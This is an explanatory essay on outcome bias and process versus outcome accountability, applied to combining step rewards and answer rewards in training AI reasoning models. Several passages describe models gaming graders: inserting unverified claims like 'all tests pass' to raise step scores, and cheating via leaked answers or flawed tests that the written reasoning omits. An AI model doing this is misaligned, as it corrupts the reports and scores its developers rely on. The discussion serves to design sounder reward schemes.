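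In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff (2003) asked five groups of 20 students to read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. For each of the other groups, the account also presented a different one of the four outcomes as the true one, and the students estimated the same probabilities from the information in the account.

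| Outcome | Estimate without knowing the result | Estimate when told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, people rated an outcome as more likely after hearing that it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a later experiment, he told people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known without it.

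The result also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students used a seven-point scale to rate the relevance of the account's statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

This second effect is a particular problem for grading reasoning step by step. If the ceasefire collapses, the supervisor may find the analyst's paragraph on troop movements perceptive and her paragraph on the peace talks irrelevant. If the ceasefire holds, he may think the reverse. Even if he marks each paragraph separately, his marks would partly reflect the outcome.

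Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's hindsight bias experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from a group that promotes reproducible research, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 people, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, while two from 2024 and 2025 found no effect. Baron and Hershey's results on outcome bias don't depend on hindsight bias, because they told participants the odds. In an ordinary review, where nobody knows the odds, the two biases could add up.

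### When the result is evidence

Considering the result when judging a decision can be reasonable. According to Baron and Hershey, the result adds nothing when the judge already knows everything the decision maker knew. But when the decision maker knew more, a bad result may be a sign that she ignored a warning. They think judging by results is most useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

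How much a result reveals depends on how much more often sound reasoning succeeds than unsound reasoning. Suppose that half of all solutions to a type of problem are soundly reasoned, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 30 per cent. If a solution reaches the right answer, the chance that its reasoning was sound is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

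If it reaches a wrong answer, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

A failure is stronger evidence than a success here, because sound reasoning seldom fails while unsound reasoning often succeeds.

Now suppose that sound reasoning succeeds 55 per cent of the time and unsound reasoning 45 per cent, which may be closer to the rates for forecasting a ceasefire. A success then raises the chance that the reasoning was sound only from 50 to 55 per cent. If an analyst reasons soundly, a supervisor who starts at 50 per cent would need to see the results of roughly 150 forecasts to become 95 per cent sure of it. In the roulette experiment the two rates are equal, so a win should not change the rating. People show outcome bias when they treat a result as stronger evidence than these rates justify.

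How much the final answer should change a grader's judgment also depends on how confident she is after reading the solution. Suppose she is already 95 per cent sure that it is sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 30 per cent. A right answer should raise her confidence only to 98 per cent, but a wrong answer should lower it to 73 per cent, which is a good reason to read the solution again.

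Results can also mislead because people act on the reasoning. Tetlock and Mellers describe self-negating prophecies, in which a sound prediction looks wrong because policy makers acted on it. If officials read the analyst's memo and send mediators, the ceasefire may hold because of her warning. This does not happen in algebra, because people's reactions to a solution don't change the correct answer.

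### Step labels that come from results

In AI training, results can influence step scores even when the grader never sees a final answer. Paying people to label steps is expensive, so Wang and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, Math-Shepherd, in 2023. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as estimating whether a step is correct by checking whether sampled continuations can reach the correct final answer.

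To label the fourth line of an algebra solution this way, a developer deletes everything after it and has a model finish the solution several times. A program checks each final answer. The label can be the share of continuations that reach the right answer, or "good" if at least one does. After repeating this for many steps, the developer trains a process reward model on the labels.

The label measures how likely this model is to finish correctly from this point, which is different from whether the step is sound. Suppose the developer samples ten continuations for each of these steps:

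| Step | Chance that one continuation succeeds | Average label, scoring by share | Chance of the label "good" if one success is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step, easy problem | 90% | 0.90 | Almost 100% |
| Wrong step, easy problem | 30% | 0.30 | 97% |
| Sound step, hard problem | 5% | 0.05 | 40% |

Under both rules, a wrong step in an easy problem gets a better label than a sound step in a hard one. Sampling more continuations would measure the share of successes more precisely, but that share would still depend on how hard the rest of the problem is. If one success is enough, more samples would make a wrong step more likely to pass.

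A continuation can succeed after a wrong step because the model corrects the error, makes a second mistake that cancels it, or guesses correctly. Gan and colleagues point out that current reasoning models can detect and revise their earlier mistakes. The better a model gets at this, the higher this kind of label will rate its mistakes. If the model's answer doesn't depend on its written steps at all, every step before a right answer gets a good label, even one like "there are 2 days in a day".

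Averaging over many continuations avoids the simplest form of outcome bias, in which one lucky result decides the rating. A cruder method, which Gan and colleagues used for comparison, uses the result of the whole solution as the target for every step. In the algebra example, the three correct lines before the mistake would get 0 if the solution ended with x = 7 and 1 if it ended with x = 14.

Labels based on continuations also have an advantage over human labels like Lightman's, because they can show which steps are reasonable but make no progress. A developer can compare the success rate of continuations before and after a step. A true but irrelevant remark would leave the rate about the same, while a step that lowers it from 90 to 30 per cent probably contains a mistake, even if it looks fine.

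Gan and colleagues propose a grader that accounts for recovery from errors. For each step, it estimates the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning and the chance that the step repairs an earlier error. Human labels train its estimates for individual steps, and the final answer trains its estimate of whether the reasoning is sound at the end. Because that last estimate depends on all the earlier ones, training on the final answer also changes how the grader scores earlier steps.

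This can go wrong in the same way as the supervisor's second reading of the memo. Suppose the grader thinks the fourth line of an algebra solution has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. It also thinks that the fifth line has a 10 per cent chance of repairing such an error and no chance of adding one. If the final answer is right, the chance that the fourth line was sound rises to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%.

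Training therefore pushes the grader towards trusting that line. That trust is usually justified, but if the model wrote 5x = 6x − 7 and then x = 14, the grader learns to trust an incorrect step.

Gan and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training on examples that a language model had filtered, so that fewer combined a right answer with unsound reasoning. Uesato's study and *FindTheFlaws* showed that unsound solutions with right answers are common in some settings.

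Outcome bias may have affected Uesato's figures. The people checking for mistakes could see that the answers were right, which could have made them more lenient. If so, the true share of faulty solutions was higher than reported.

### Hiding the result from the grader

One remedy for outcome bias is to have evaluators judge before they see the result. Brownback and Kuhn tested this in the die game. Players who had to decide on a punishment without seeing the roll reduced it by $0.57 for each number their partner had bought, 58 per cent more than the $0.36 reduction by players who saw the roll. But each group had only 33 players, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time even if hiding the roll had no effect.

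People rarely choose to judge without knowing the result. In another version, players could decide whether to see the roll before setting the punishment. Nearly 90 per cent looked when it was free, and 30 per cent looked when it cost 25 cents. An organization that wants blind judgments therefore has to require them.

AI developers can do this easily by removing the final line, the reference answer and any test results from what the grader sees. They can also run a model grader again without the answer. For forecasts, though, a developer has to check when the grader's training data end, because text from August may include what happened in July.

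Baron and Hershey studied how people rate whole decisions, so their effect sizes don't show how much a visible answer would sway a human or model grading reasoning steps. Developers could measure this directly by having a grader score the same steps with a right answer, with a wrong answer and with no answer. The version with no answer would also provide the baseline missing from the heart operation studies. The test works best on steps that experts have already checked, because a visible answer should not change the score of a step already known to be sound or unsound.

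Hiding the result from graders isn't enough if the model can hint at it. In another version of the die game, the partner saw the roll and decided whether to show it to the other player, who then set the punishment. Partners revealed 85 per cent of the lucky rolls and 46 per cent of the unlucky ones. A language model could do something similar by ending a step with "this checks out" or "all tests pass". If such remarks raise its step scores, training will make them more common. Graders should therefore give credit for a check only if they can see it.

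Hiding results from the grader should help most when a single result reveals little about the quality of the reasoning and the grader has the same information as the model, as with a ceasefire forecast or advice to one patient about a risky operation. MONA's overseer also judges without seeing results, but to prevent multi-step reward hacking rather than outcome bias.

In mathematics, hiding the result discards strong evidence. If every step of a solution is valid, the answer must be right, so a wrong answer proves that at least one step is wrong. In the problem about Alice and Bob's bags, Lightman's grader would have known to look for an error if given the right answer. But a grader who knows only that an error exists still has to find it, and under pressure might blame a step that is merely unusual.

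A right answer is weaker evidence, but it can protect good work from a mistaken grader. Tetlock and Mellers argue that judging analysts partly on results protects dissenters, whose colleagues may call their methods deficient because their conclusions are unpopular. Similarly, when a model keeps getting right answers by a method the grader marks down, the grader may be wrong.

The other possibility is that the model is cheating. Baron and Hershey's point about deception applies because the chain of thought may leave out the cheating. If the written reasoning is too weak to explain how often the model succeeds, developers have a reason to look for leaked answers or flawed tests. They can discover this mismatch only by comparing the step scores with the results.

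Developers can keep most of the benefits of grading both with and without the result by having the grader score each step before seeing the result. They can then reveal the result and have someone re-examine the solutions where it disagrees with the scores. The first scores stay on record, so anyone can see how much the result changed the judgment.

Developers should re-examine successes as well as failures. Baron and Hershey note that people seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. A developer who re-examines only failures will catch the sound-looking solution that ended with the wrong answer, x = 7, but will keep rewarding the one that made the same slip and still reached the correct answer, x = 14.

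## Do people do better when judged on both process and outcome?

Most organizations judge people on both process and outcome, but few researchers have tested the combination. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested it in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged on process alone and slightly less accurate than those judged on outcome alone. They were also almost as good as the process group at explaining their forecasts in ways that helped others.

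### A ten-month forecasting tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament. Chang and colleagues ran their experiment in its fourth year, from August 2014 to June 2015. They recruited 1,850 people through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Nearly all had a university degree, and 39 per cent had taken part the year before.

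The researchers asked 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and gave a probability for each. They could add written reasons and change their forecasts until the question closed.

Everyone first took a 90-minute online course. It taught them to look up how often similar events had happened before, search for information, revise forecasts as news arrived and review their mistakes. It also covered politics, such as the goals of powerful leaders and the rules of institutions. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

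- **Outcome accountability:** only the accuracy of their forecasts would count, however they made them.
- **Process accountability:** only the quality of their forecasting process would count, so bad luck on a question could not lower their score.
- **Mixed accountability:** process and accuracy would count equally.

They also randomly assigned about a third of the people in each group to work alone and the rest to teams of 13, whose members could share forecasts and reasons. All three groups learned how the questions turned out, as the students in de Langhe's process groups did.

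Chang and colleagues wanted a form of process accountability that was less rigid than a checklist but clearer than answering to an unknown reader with unknown standards. The course taught forecasters methods and let them decide which ones suited each question.

### Scoring forecasts and scoring reasons

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). For each possible answer, they took the difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. They squared the differences and added them up. If the intelligence analyst gives a ceasefire a 70 per cent chance of collapsing and it collapses, her score is

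(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18.

If the ceasefire holds, her score is 0.98. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5 either way.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and an analyst who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect an average of 0.42 if she reports 70 and 0.50 if she reports 90. The researchers scored each forecast every day the question stayed open and averaged the results, so people gained by being right early.

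The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from four behaviours that the researchers chose because they correlated with accuracy in three years of tournament data. These were how often people updated a forecast, how many links they put in their written reasons, how many news stories they opened on the site and how many of their comments they marked as important. Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers had built this half of the score, but not which behaviours counted.

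The other half came from trained forecasters in another part of the tournament, who were not competing with the people they rated. They gave each explanation between one and five points for how much it helped their own forecasting and how well it applied the course. On average, 11 people rated each explanation, without seeing who wrote it or what probability the writer had given. The raters were forecasting the same questions, which were still open, so knowing the result could not bias their ratings.

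### Which group forecast best?

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts in each group and scored the average as if it came from one person. As a rough guide to what these scores mean, the last column gives the probability that a forecaster would have to put on the correct answer to every two-answer question to get the same score.

| Group | Brier score of the pooled forecast | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
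|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Mixed | 0.297 | 61% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |

Across 135 questions, the process group did worse than the outcome group by 0.23 standard deviations and worse than the mixed group by 0.15. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Judging people on accuracy as well as process therefore closed about three fifths of the gap between the process and outcome groups.

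The groups differed less among individual forecasters. The process group's Brier scores were 0.018 worse than the outcome group's, which was barely statistically significant. The difference was not significant when the researchers measured errors without squaring them. The mixed and outcome groups did not differ reliably on either measure.

Individuals judged on process and those judged on outcome were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones. A 45-minute laboratory session could not have shown such a change. The group judged on both kept up with the outcome group throughout. In the pooled forecasts, the outcome group's lead over the process group also grew as each question neared its closing date. Chang and colleagues had predicted that process accountability would help at first, by protecting beginners from common mistakes,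 and hold people back later. The individual scores support only the second prediction.

Process accountability got people to follow the guidelines more diligently. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using more of the course's methods were also more accurate, according to the study's appendix, *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*. Yet the process group, which had the strongest reason to use the methods, was the least accurate. One explanation is that skilled or motivated people chose to use the methods more, and rewarding others for using them did not produce the same skill.

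Another comparison fits this explanation. A separate group of forecasters was also accountable for outcomes but did not take the course. Their pooled forecast scored 0.269, about the same as the 0.277 scored by the outcome group that took it. The course had improved accuracy in earlier years, so it was a reasonable basis for a process score. But a behaviour that predicts good results among people who choose it freely may predict them less well once people earn points for it.

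Chang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think results contain lessons the guidelines did not include, and that people judged on results had more reason to look for them.

### Getting others to use your reasons

An organization also benefits when its members learn from one another. The tournament measured this by asking raters whether an explanation had led them to change their own forecast. In an example from the appendix, one forecaster put the chance of an official no-fly zone over part of Syria at 15 per cent. He explained that it would require either the Syrian government's cooperation or the destruction of its air defences, and that both were unlikely. A rater who had forecast 30 per cent found this explanation very useful and lowered her forecast to 15. Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so the change improved her Brier score from 0.18 to 0.045.

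Raters changed their forecasts after reading 10.6 per cent of the process group's explanations, 9.9 per cent of the mixed group's and 8.2 per cent of the outcome group's. About 85 per cent of the changes improved accuracy, so every 1,000 readings led to roughly 90, 84 and 70 improved forecasts respectively. The three groups' explanations did not differ in how much each change helped. Process accountability made explanations more persuasive and, because raters usually moved in the right direction, more useful.

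Raters also gave the process and mixed groups slightly higher marks for usefulness, by 0.17 and 0.14 points on the five-point scale. This difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the explanations and the number of methods their writers had used, so raters may have given some of the extra marks for length. But more accurate forecasters tended to write the explanations that raters found most useful, so the ratings were not just a measure of length.

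Mixed accountability was not the best on either measure, but it came close on both. Whether an agency should prefer it to outcome accountability depends on how much its analysts need to learn from one another.

### How far to trust the tournament

Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability. The unaccountable group's pooled forecast scored 0.411, against 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group on the same separate platform. But the researchers acknowledge that the groups were not well matched and that they did not assign people to the unaccountable group at random. The unaccountable forecasters also received no training or feedback.

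The researchers estimate that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did. They based this on two gaps in accuracy: 0.49 standard deviations between outcome accountability and none, and 0.23 between outcome and process accountability. The estimate therefore depends on the weak comparison with no accountability, but the ranking of the three randomly assigned groups does not.

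They also tried only one version of each regime. They point out that supporters of process accountability can object that the guidelines were vague or wrong, or that feedback came too slowly. Outcome forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month. Process forecasters received scores monthly, but for the first three months they got examples of good explanations instead of ratings of their own explanations.

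In the letter to process forecasters reproduced in the appendix, the researchers begin by saying that they will judge the accuracy of the forecasts, then describe the process score. This may be a copying mistake, but if forecasters received the letter in that form, it could have blurred the difference between the groups.

More people also dropped out of the process and mixed groups, which kept about 80 per cent of their members, while the outcome group kept 85 per cent. If the least committed forecasters left, the ranking could be slightly off. The tests on pooled forecasts measure variation between questions, so they do not show how much the gaps between groups would change with different people.

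The tournament also made it easier to learn from results, because forecasters were given more than 130 questions with clear answers and found out those answers within months. Chang and colleagues leave open whether outcome accountability would work as well with fewer chances to learn. They suggest that process accountability may work best where people must coordinate their work, or where following standard practice reliably produces good results.

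### How each regime decays

Chang and colleagues weighted process and outcome equally all season, but argue that organizations should adjust the weights to the people, the task and how reliably a good process leads to good results. Tetlock and Mellers had proposed a similar system for intelligence agencies, in which process counts more for some tasks, outcome counts more for others, and the two count equally for the rest.

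They argue for a mixture partly because they think each kind of accountability becomes corrupt in its own way. Under process accountability, colleagues may approve one another's methods as a favour, and reviewers may miss errors because they think alike or fear a dogmatic superior. The paperwork can still look rigorous. Checking forecasts against events would reveal the problem, because the paperwork would keep passing review while the forecasts kept failing.

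Under outcome accountability, analysts may stay close to the consensus, since a manager can't dismiss everyone for the same mistake. An analyst who has already taken a bold position may defend it as right but early. Analysts may also withhold information from colleagues or sabotage their work, although Tetlock and Mellers think that scoring whole teams would reduce this. Managers may count wrong forecasts as "almost right". A process rule could prevent some of this. For example, if the agency requires each memo to state a date and what would count as a collapse, the analyst cannot redefine her forecast in July.

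Tetlock and Mellers also warn that accountability may change which mistakes analysts make without improving their judgment. If the agency punishes analysts only for failing to predict that a ceasefire will collapse, they will predict collapse more often, so they will miss fewer collapses but raise more false alarms. They may be no better at telling a fragile ceasefire from a stable one. The Brier score avoids this problem because it penalises both kinds of mistake.

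Managers may choose a type of accountability based on how much they trust the people being judged. Patil and colleagues describe a 2013 survey in which American liberals tended to want strict outcome accountability for corporate managers carrying out equal-opportunity laws, while conservatives wanted it for public school teachers. Learning that people had cheated under such a system rarely changed their minds. Liberals blamed the system when teachers cheated but blamed the managers when managers cheated, and conservatives did the reverse. Tetlock and Mellers therefore advise organizations to keep employees from seeing outcome accountability as a sign of distrust.

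### Too much conformity and too much deviation

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish between two mistakes people make when conditions change, sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. Suppose the analyst's guidelines tell her to start from the fact that most ceasefires with outside mediators last at least six months. She conforms too much if she keeps the same forecast after the mediators go home, and deviates too much if she abandons the guideline because one general gave an angry speech.

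Chang and colleagues use this research to explain why each kind of accountability might encourage a different mistake. People who must follow well-defined guidelines can easily protect themselves by saying they followed them. People judged only on results lack that protection and may try anything at first, but over time they can discover which departures from the guidelines work.

Judging the analyst on process and outcome together might limit both mistakes, since the analyst would lose marks for ignoring the mediators' departure and for ignoring the guideline without good reason. But Patil and colleagues warn in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that such mixtures often go wrong. In teams that reward both individual and group results, members tend to concentrate on one goal and neglect the other. Competing goals can also delay decisions.

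The mixed group in the tournament showed little sign of this, but its two goals mostly agreed because the researchers had chosen the behavioural half of the process score for its link with accuracy. An organization whose procedures have no such link would put its staff under more strain.

### Why rewarding what is easy to measure can backfire

Both regimes reward only what someone can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed mathematically that such rewards can draw effort away from the parts of a job that nobody can measure. Their main example is paying teachers for their students' test scores, which encourages teachers to focus on the basic skills tested but may leave less time for curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a statewide test.

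Their simplest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether he is courteous or attentive to detail. The model makes three assumptions:

1. The builder enjoys working up to a point, so he will put in some effort for a fixed fee.
2. He finds the two kinds of work equally tiring and does not mind how he divides his effort.
3. The job is worth nothing to the owner if he neglects the unmeasured part entirely.

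Under these assumptions, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind financial risk. He will divide his effort as the owner asks if he gets a fixed fee, but with any bonus, however small, each hour spent on details costs him money, so he spends none on them.

Suppose the analyst is willing to work eight hours a day for a salary, dividing her time between her own forecasts, which the agency can score, and helping colleagues, which it can't. For simplicity, suppose also that the value of her day is the hours she spends on forecasts multiplied by the hours she spends helping. If she spends four hours on each, her day is worth 16. If the agency adds a bonus for accurate forecasts, she may work nine hours, all on forecasts, and her day is then worth 9 × 0 = 0.

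In most jobs, the two kinds of work compete only partly. For these cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus rate *b* for the measured work:

b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each kind of work becomes harder for the worker as she does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much doing one kind makes the other harder, and it is negative if one makes the other easier. Her dislike of risk is *r*, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measure. If *r*, σ², B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1, the best bonus rate is:

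| How the two kinds of work interact | C₁₂ | Best bonus rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other easier | −0.5 | 0.86 |
| Neither affects the other | 0 | 0.50 |
| They compete | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| They compete strongly | 0.9 | 0.08 |

The amount of luck in the measure is the same in every row, so the bonus shrinks only because rewarding one kind of work draws effort away from the other. If the unmeasured work is valuable enough, the formula gives a negative rate, meaning the employer should discourage the measured work.

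Holmstrom and Milgrom offer examples that fit the theory but do not test it directly. A fast-food franchisee keeps at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while the manager of a similar company-owned store usually gets no explicit bonus. The franchisee also owns the business, so she has a reason to protect its long-term value. A bonus for this year's sales could tempt the manager, who has no such stake, to neglect that value.

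### Weak incentives or a mixture?

Combining two scores can solve this problem if the second measures work that the first leaves out. In the tournament, the accuracy score gave forecasters no reason to explain themselves well, and the outcome group's explanations persuaded the fewest readers. The mixed group's score included peer ratings that rewarded good explanations, and its explanations persuaded readers almost as often as the process group's did. Forecasting and explaining could both be measured, so there was little reason to weaken the incentives for either.

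Holmstrom and Milgrom's result favours weak incentives when neither score measures an important task that competes for the same time. Suppose the agency scores the analyst's forecasts for accuracy and her memos for method, but her most valuable work is warning her supervisor about dangers that nobody has asked about. Adding the memo score gives her a second reason to neglect the warnings. The agency may do better by reducing both bonuses and relying mainly on her salary, even if it can measure her forecasts and memos perfectly.

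Weak incentives work only if the analyst will write some warnings without a bonus. If she will not, a fixed salary reduces her effort on forecasts without producing any warnings. An agency therefore needs to know what its analysts would do for a salary alone before choosing between weaker bonuses and a better mixture of scores.

Employers can also separate the two kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under their assumptions, an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weaker incentives. The agency could pay some analysts for accurate forecasts and employ others on a fixed salary to look for dangers that nobody has asked about. The forecasting bonus would then no longer draw time away from warnings, but the forecasters would still have little reason to report dangers they notice.

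## What do mixed regimes suggest for combining step and outcome rewards?

Developers have combined step scores with checked answers in several ways, nearly always on mathematics and with small models. Simple mixtures, like the forecasting tournament's equal weighting of process and accuracy, have had uneven results. Designs in which the checked answer limits or corrects the step scores have done better, although the gains are smaller than the headline figures suggest.

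### Adding the two scores

The simplest design is the weighted sum, R = λ × R_process + (1 − λ) × R_outcome. Suppose a grader approves every step of an algebra solution with the wrong final answer, but only two of the five steps in another solution with the right one.

| Attempt | Process score | Outcome score | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, every step approved | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
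| Right answer, 40% of steps approved | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.46 |

Training strengthens whichever attempt scores higher, so it favours the right answer at λ = 0.5 and the wrong one at λ = 0.9. The order flips at

λ = 1 ÷ (1 + difference in process scores) = 1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625.

The difference in step scores can't exceed 1, so every right answer ranks above every wrong one when λ is below 0.5. With a higher λ, a grader can mark down lucky guesses more heavily, but it can also reward a solution that must contain a mistake.

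Palandye and colleagues tested three values of λ on their half-billion-parameter model and compared them with each score alone.

| Reward | Correct answers on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| λ = 0.1 | 49.3% |
| λ = 0.5 | 57.4% |
| λ = 0.9 | 61.1% |
| Process only | 63.7% |

The equal mixture performed between the two pure rewards, as the mixed group did in the tournament, but here the process reward did better than the outcome reward. This may be because the program scored steps by comparing them with a reference solution, whose last calculation normally gives the answer. A model could hardly get full marks for its steps and still give a wrong answer, so the process score already included most of the outcome score.

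The reward with λ = 0.1 did worse than the outcome reward alone, which Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. They ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

The mixture looked best on reasoning quality. In a sample of 45 problems, the reasoning was logically valid in about 10 solutions from the process-only model, 18 from the outcome-only model, 27 from the model trained at λ = 0.9 and 25 from the untrained model. The mixture may therefore have avoided damage more than it improved the reasoning. The process-only model tended to write long solutions that contradicted themselves.

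Other experiments with weighted sums found small gains or none. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trained models on abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for some evidence. It combined a reward for correct answers with one for covering the evidence and one for relating evidence and explanation in the right direction. One model averaged 52.1 per cent with all three rewards, compared with 50.3 or 50.2 per cent with the answer reward and just one of the other two. All three combinations beat the answer reward alone.

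*SARL* (2026) gave equal weight to correct answers and the structure of the reasoning. On four mathematics tests, one training algorithm averaged 71.1 per cent with the combined reward and 70.2 per cent when rewarded for answers alone. Another averaged 71.6 and 71.7 per cent respectively. The paper acknowledges that, without repeated runs, it cannot show how much of these differences is due to chance.

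Weighted sums are riskier when the step grader is a learned model, because such a model can approve steps that a reference solution would contradict. *VeriGate* tested adding the answer reward to every step score, with weights from 0 to 1. Raising the weight brought no consistent gain and sometimes lowered accuracy.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects for this by centring step scores separately for right and wrong answers. If three wrong attempts have step scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, subtracting their average of 0.6 leaves +0.4, 0 and −0.4. The better failures still score higher than the worse ones, but wrong answers as a group get no bonus. Without this correction, accuracy on a standard set of competition problems fell from 74.9 to 67.8 per cent.

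### Letting the answer decide when steps count

*VeriGate* uses step scores only when all eight of the model's attempts at a problem have failed. Otherwise, only the answers count.

How often all eight attempts fail depends on the problem. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, all eight fail 66 per cent of the time. This falls to 6 per cent when the chance is 30 per cent, and to 0.4 per cent when it is 50 per cent. Step scores therefore have less influence as the model improves, even if no one changes the reward weights.

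When the step scores do apply, each step gets credit for its own score *r* and for the scores of all the steps after it:

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

where *S* is the last step. The learning signal is

A_j = (c_j − average of all c) ÷ standard deviation of all c,

with the average and standard deviation taken over every step of every attempt at the problem.

For example, suppose two failed attempts have three steps each. The first has scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the second has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The opening steps have equal scores, but their signals are +1.7 and +0.7 because the second step was better in the first attempt.

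Dividing by the standard deviation stops the model from gaming the grader with a phrase that raises every step score for a problem by the same percentage, because the signal does not change. The model can still gain from a phrase it uses in only some of its attempts. The formula also favours early steps and long solutions, because *c* adds up more scores for them.

A comparison on the smaller of two models shows how much the gate matters. The figures are simple averages over six mathematics tests.

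| How training used the step scores | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 24.8% |
| On every problem, instead of answers | 21.7% |
| Only when every attempt failed | 27.8% |
| On every problem, multiplied into one score per solution | 10.0% |
| Multiplied into one score, only when every attempt failed | 26.7% |

Even the crude multiplied score, which did great damage when applied everywhere, worked with the gate. However, the gate's advantage over rewarding answers alone is modest. The reported gains of about 20 and 12 per cent are averages of the relative gains on the six tests. In percentage points, the small model gained 3.0 and the larger one 1.6. Most of the larger model's 12 per cent came from one contest with 30 problems, where it went from two right answers to three. Another algorithm that rewarded only answers brought the small model to 26.6 per cent, so most of its gain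 was available without step scores.

Gating also has two weaknesses. Step scores never affect the reward for a right answer, so the solution that makes a mistake on the fourth line and still ends with 14 keeps its full reward whenever another attempt fails. And if one attempt at a hard problem passes by cheating, the answers are no longer all marked wrong, so step scores are not used and training reinforces the cheat.

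### Training the grader on both kinds of label

Developers can also combine the signals earlier, when they train the step grader. Gan and colleagues did this with their grader that estimates where a solution breaks and where it recovers. They minimised

L_total = L_step + L_outcome,

where each *L* is the average of −log *p*, and *p* is the probability that the grader gave to the correct label. If a person approved a line and the grader gave it an 80 per cent chance of being sound, the loss for that line is 0.22. At 20 per cent, it would be 1.61.

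The researchers used a fifth of the step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. For each solution with step labels, they used three with only an answer label. They then compared graders trained on step labels alone, answer labels alone, and both.

| Labels used to train the grader | Accuracy when picking a finished answer | Score for spotting faulty steps | Accuracy of a model trained with the grader |
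|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 58.3 | 59.8% |
| Answers only | 74.2% | 56.2 | 61.6% |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 | 65.4% |

Answer labels were almost enough for choosing among finished solutions, but finding the faulty step took both step and answer labels. The last column shows results from reinforcement learning with VeriGate's gate, where the baseline, a model trained on answers with no step grader, scored 63.0 per cent. Using a grader trained on only one kind of label was therefore worse than using none, even though the gate applied it only to problems where every attempt had failed.

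The way the researchers combined the labels also mattered. When they added an answer label at the last step of an ordinary grader, the trained model reached 63.1 per cent, no better than without step scores. When they stopped the answer label from influencing the grader's earlier estimates, the model reached 64.2 per cent.

The gain of 2.4 points over answers alone comes entirely from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where accuracy rose from 23.3 to 38.9 per cent. Averaged over the other five tests, the model did slightly worse than the one trained on answers alone. Step scores may help most on AIME because its problems are hard, but a few AIME problems can also change the average considerably.

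Results on the value of step labels appear to conflict. The earlier paper *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not further improve a grader trained only on answers. But those labels come from checking whether continuations reach the right answer, so they may add little to what such a grader already learns. Gan and colleagues used labels from people who had read the steps, which could add something new.

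### Inferring step rewards from answers

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, dispense with step labels altogether. Their method, PRIME, uses two copies of the starting model. One stays fixed as a reference, and the other becomes the scorer. The reward for each fragment of text is

r = β × log(scorer's probability of the fragment ÷ reference's probability of the fragment),

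with β = 0.05. Logarithms add up, so the sum over all fragments gives a score for the whole solution. Training raises that sum when the final answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong. The scorer thereby learns which text is more typical of successful solutions.

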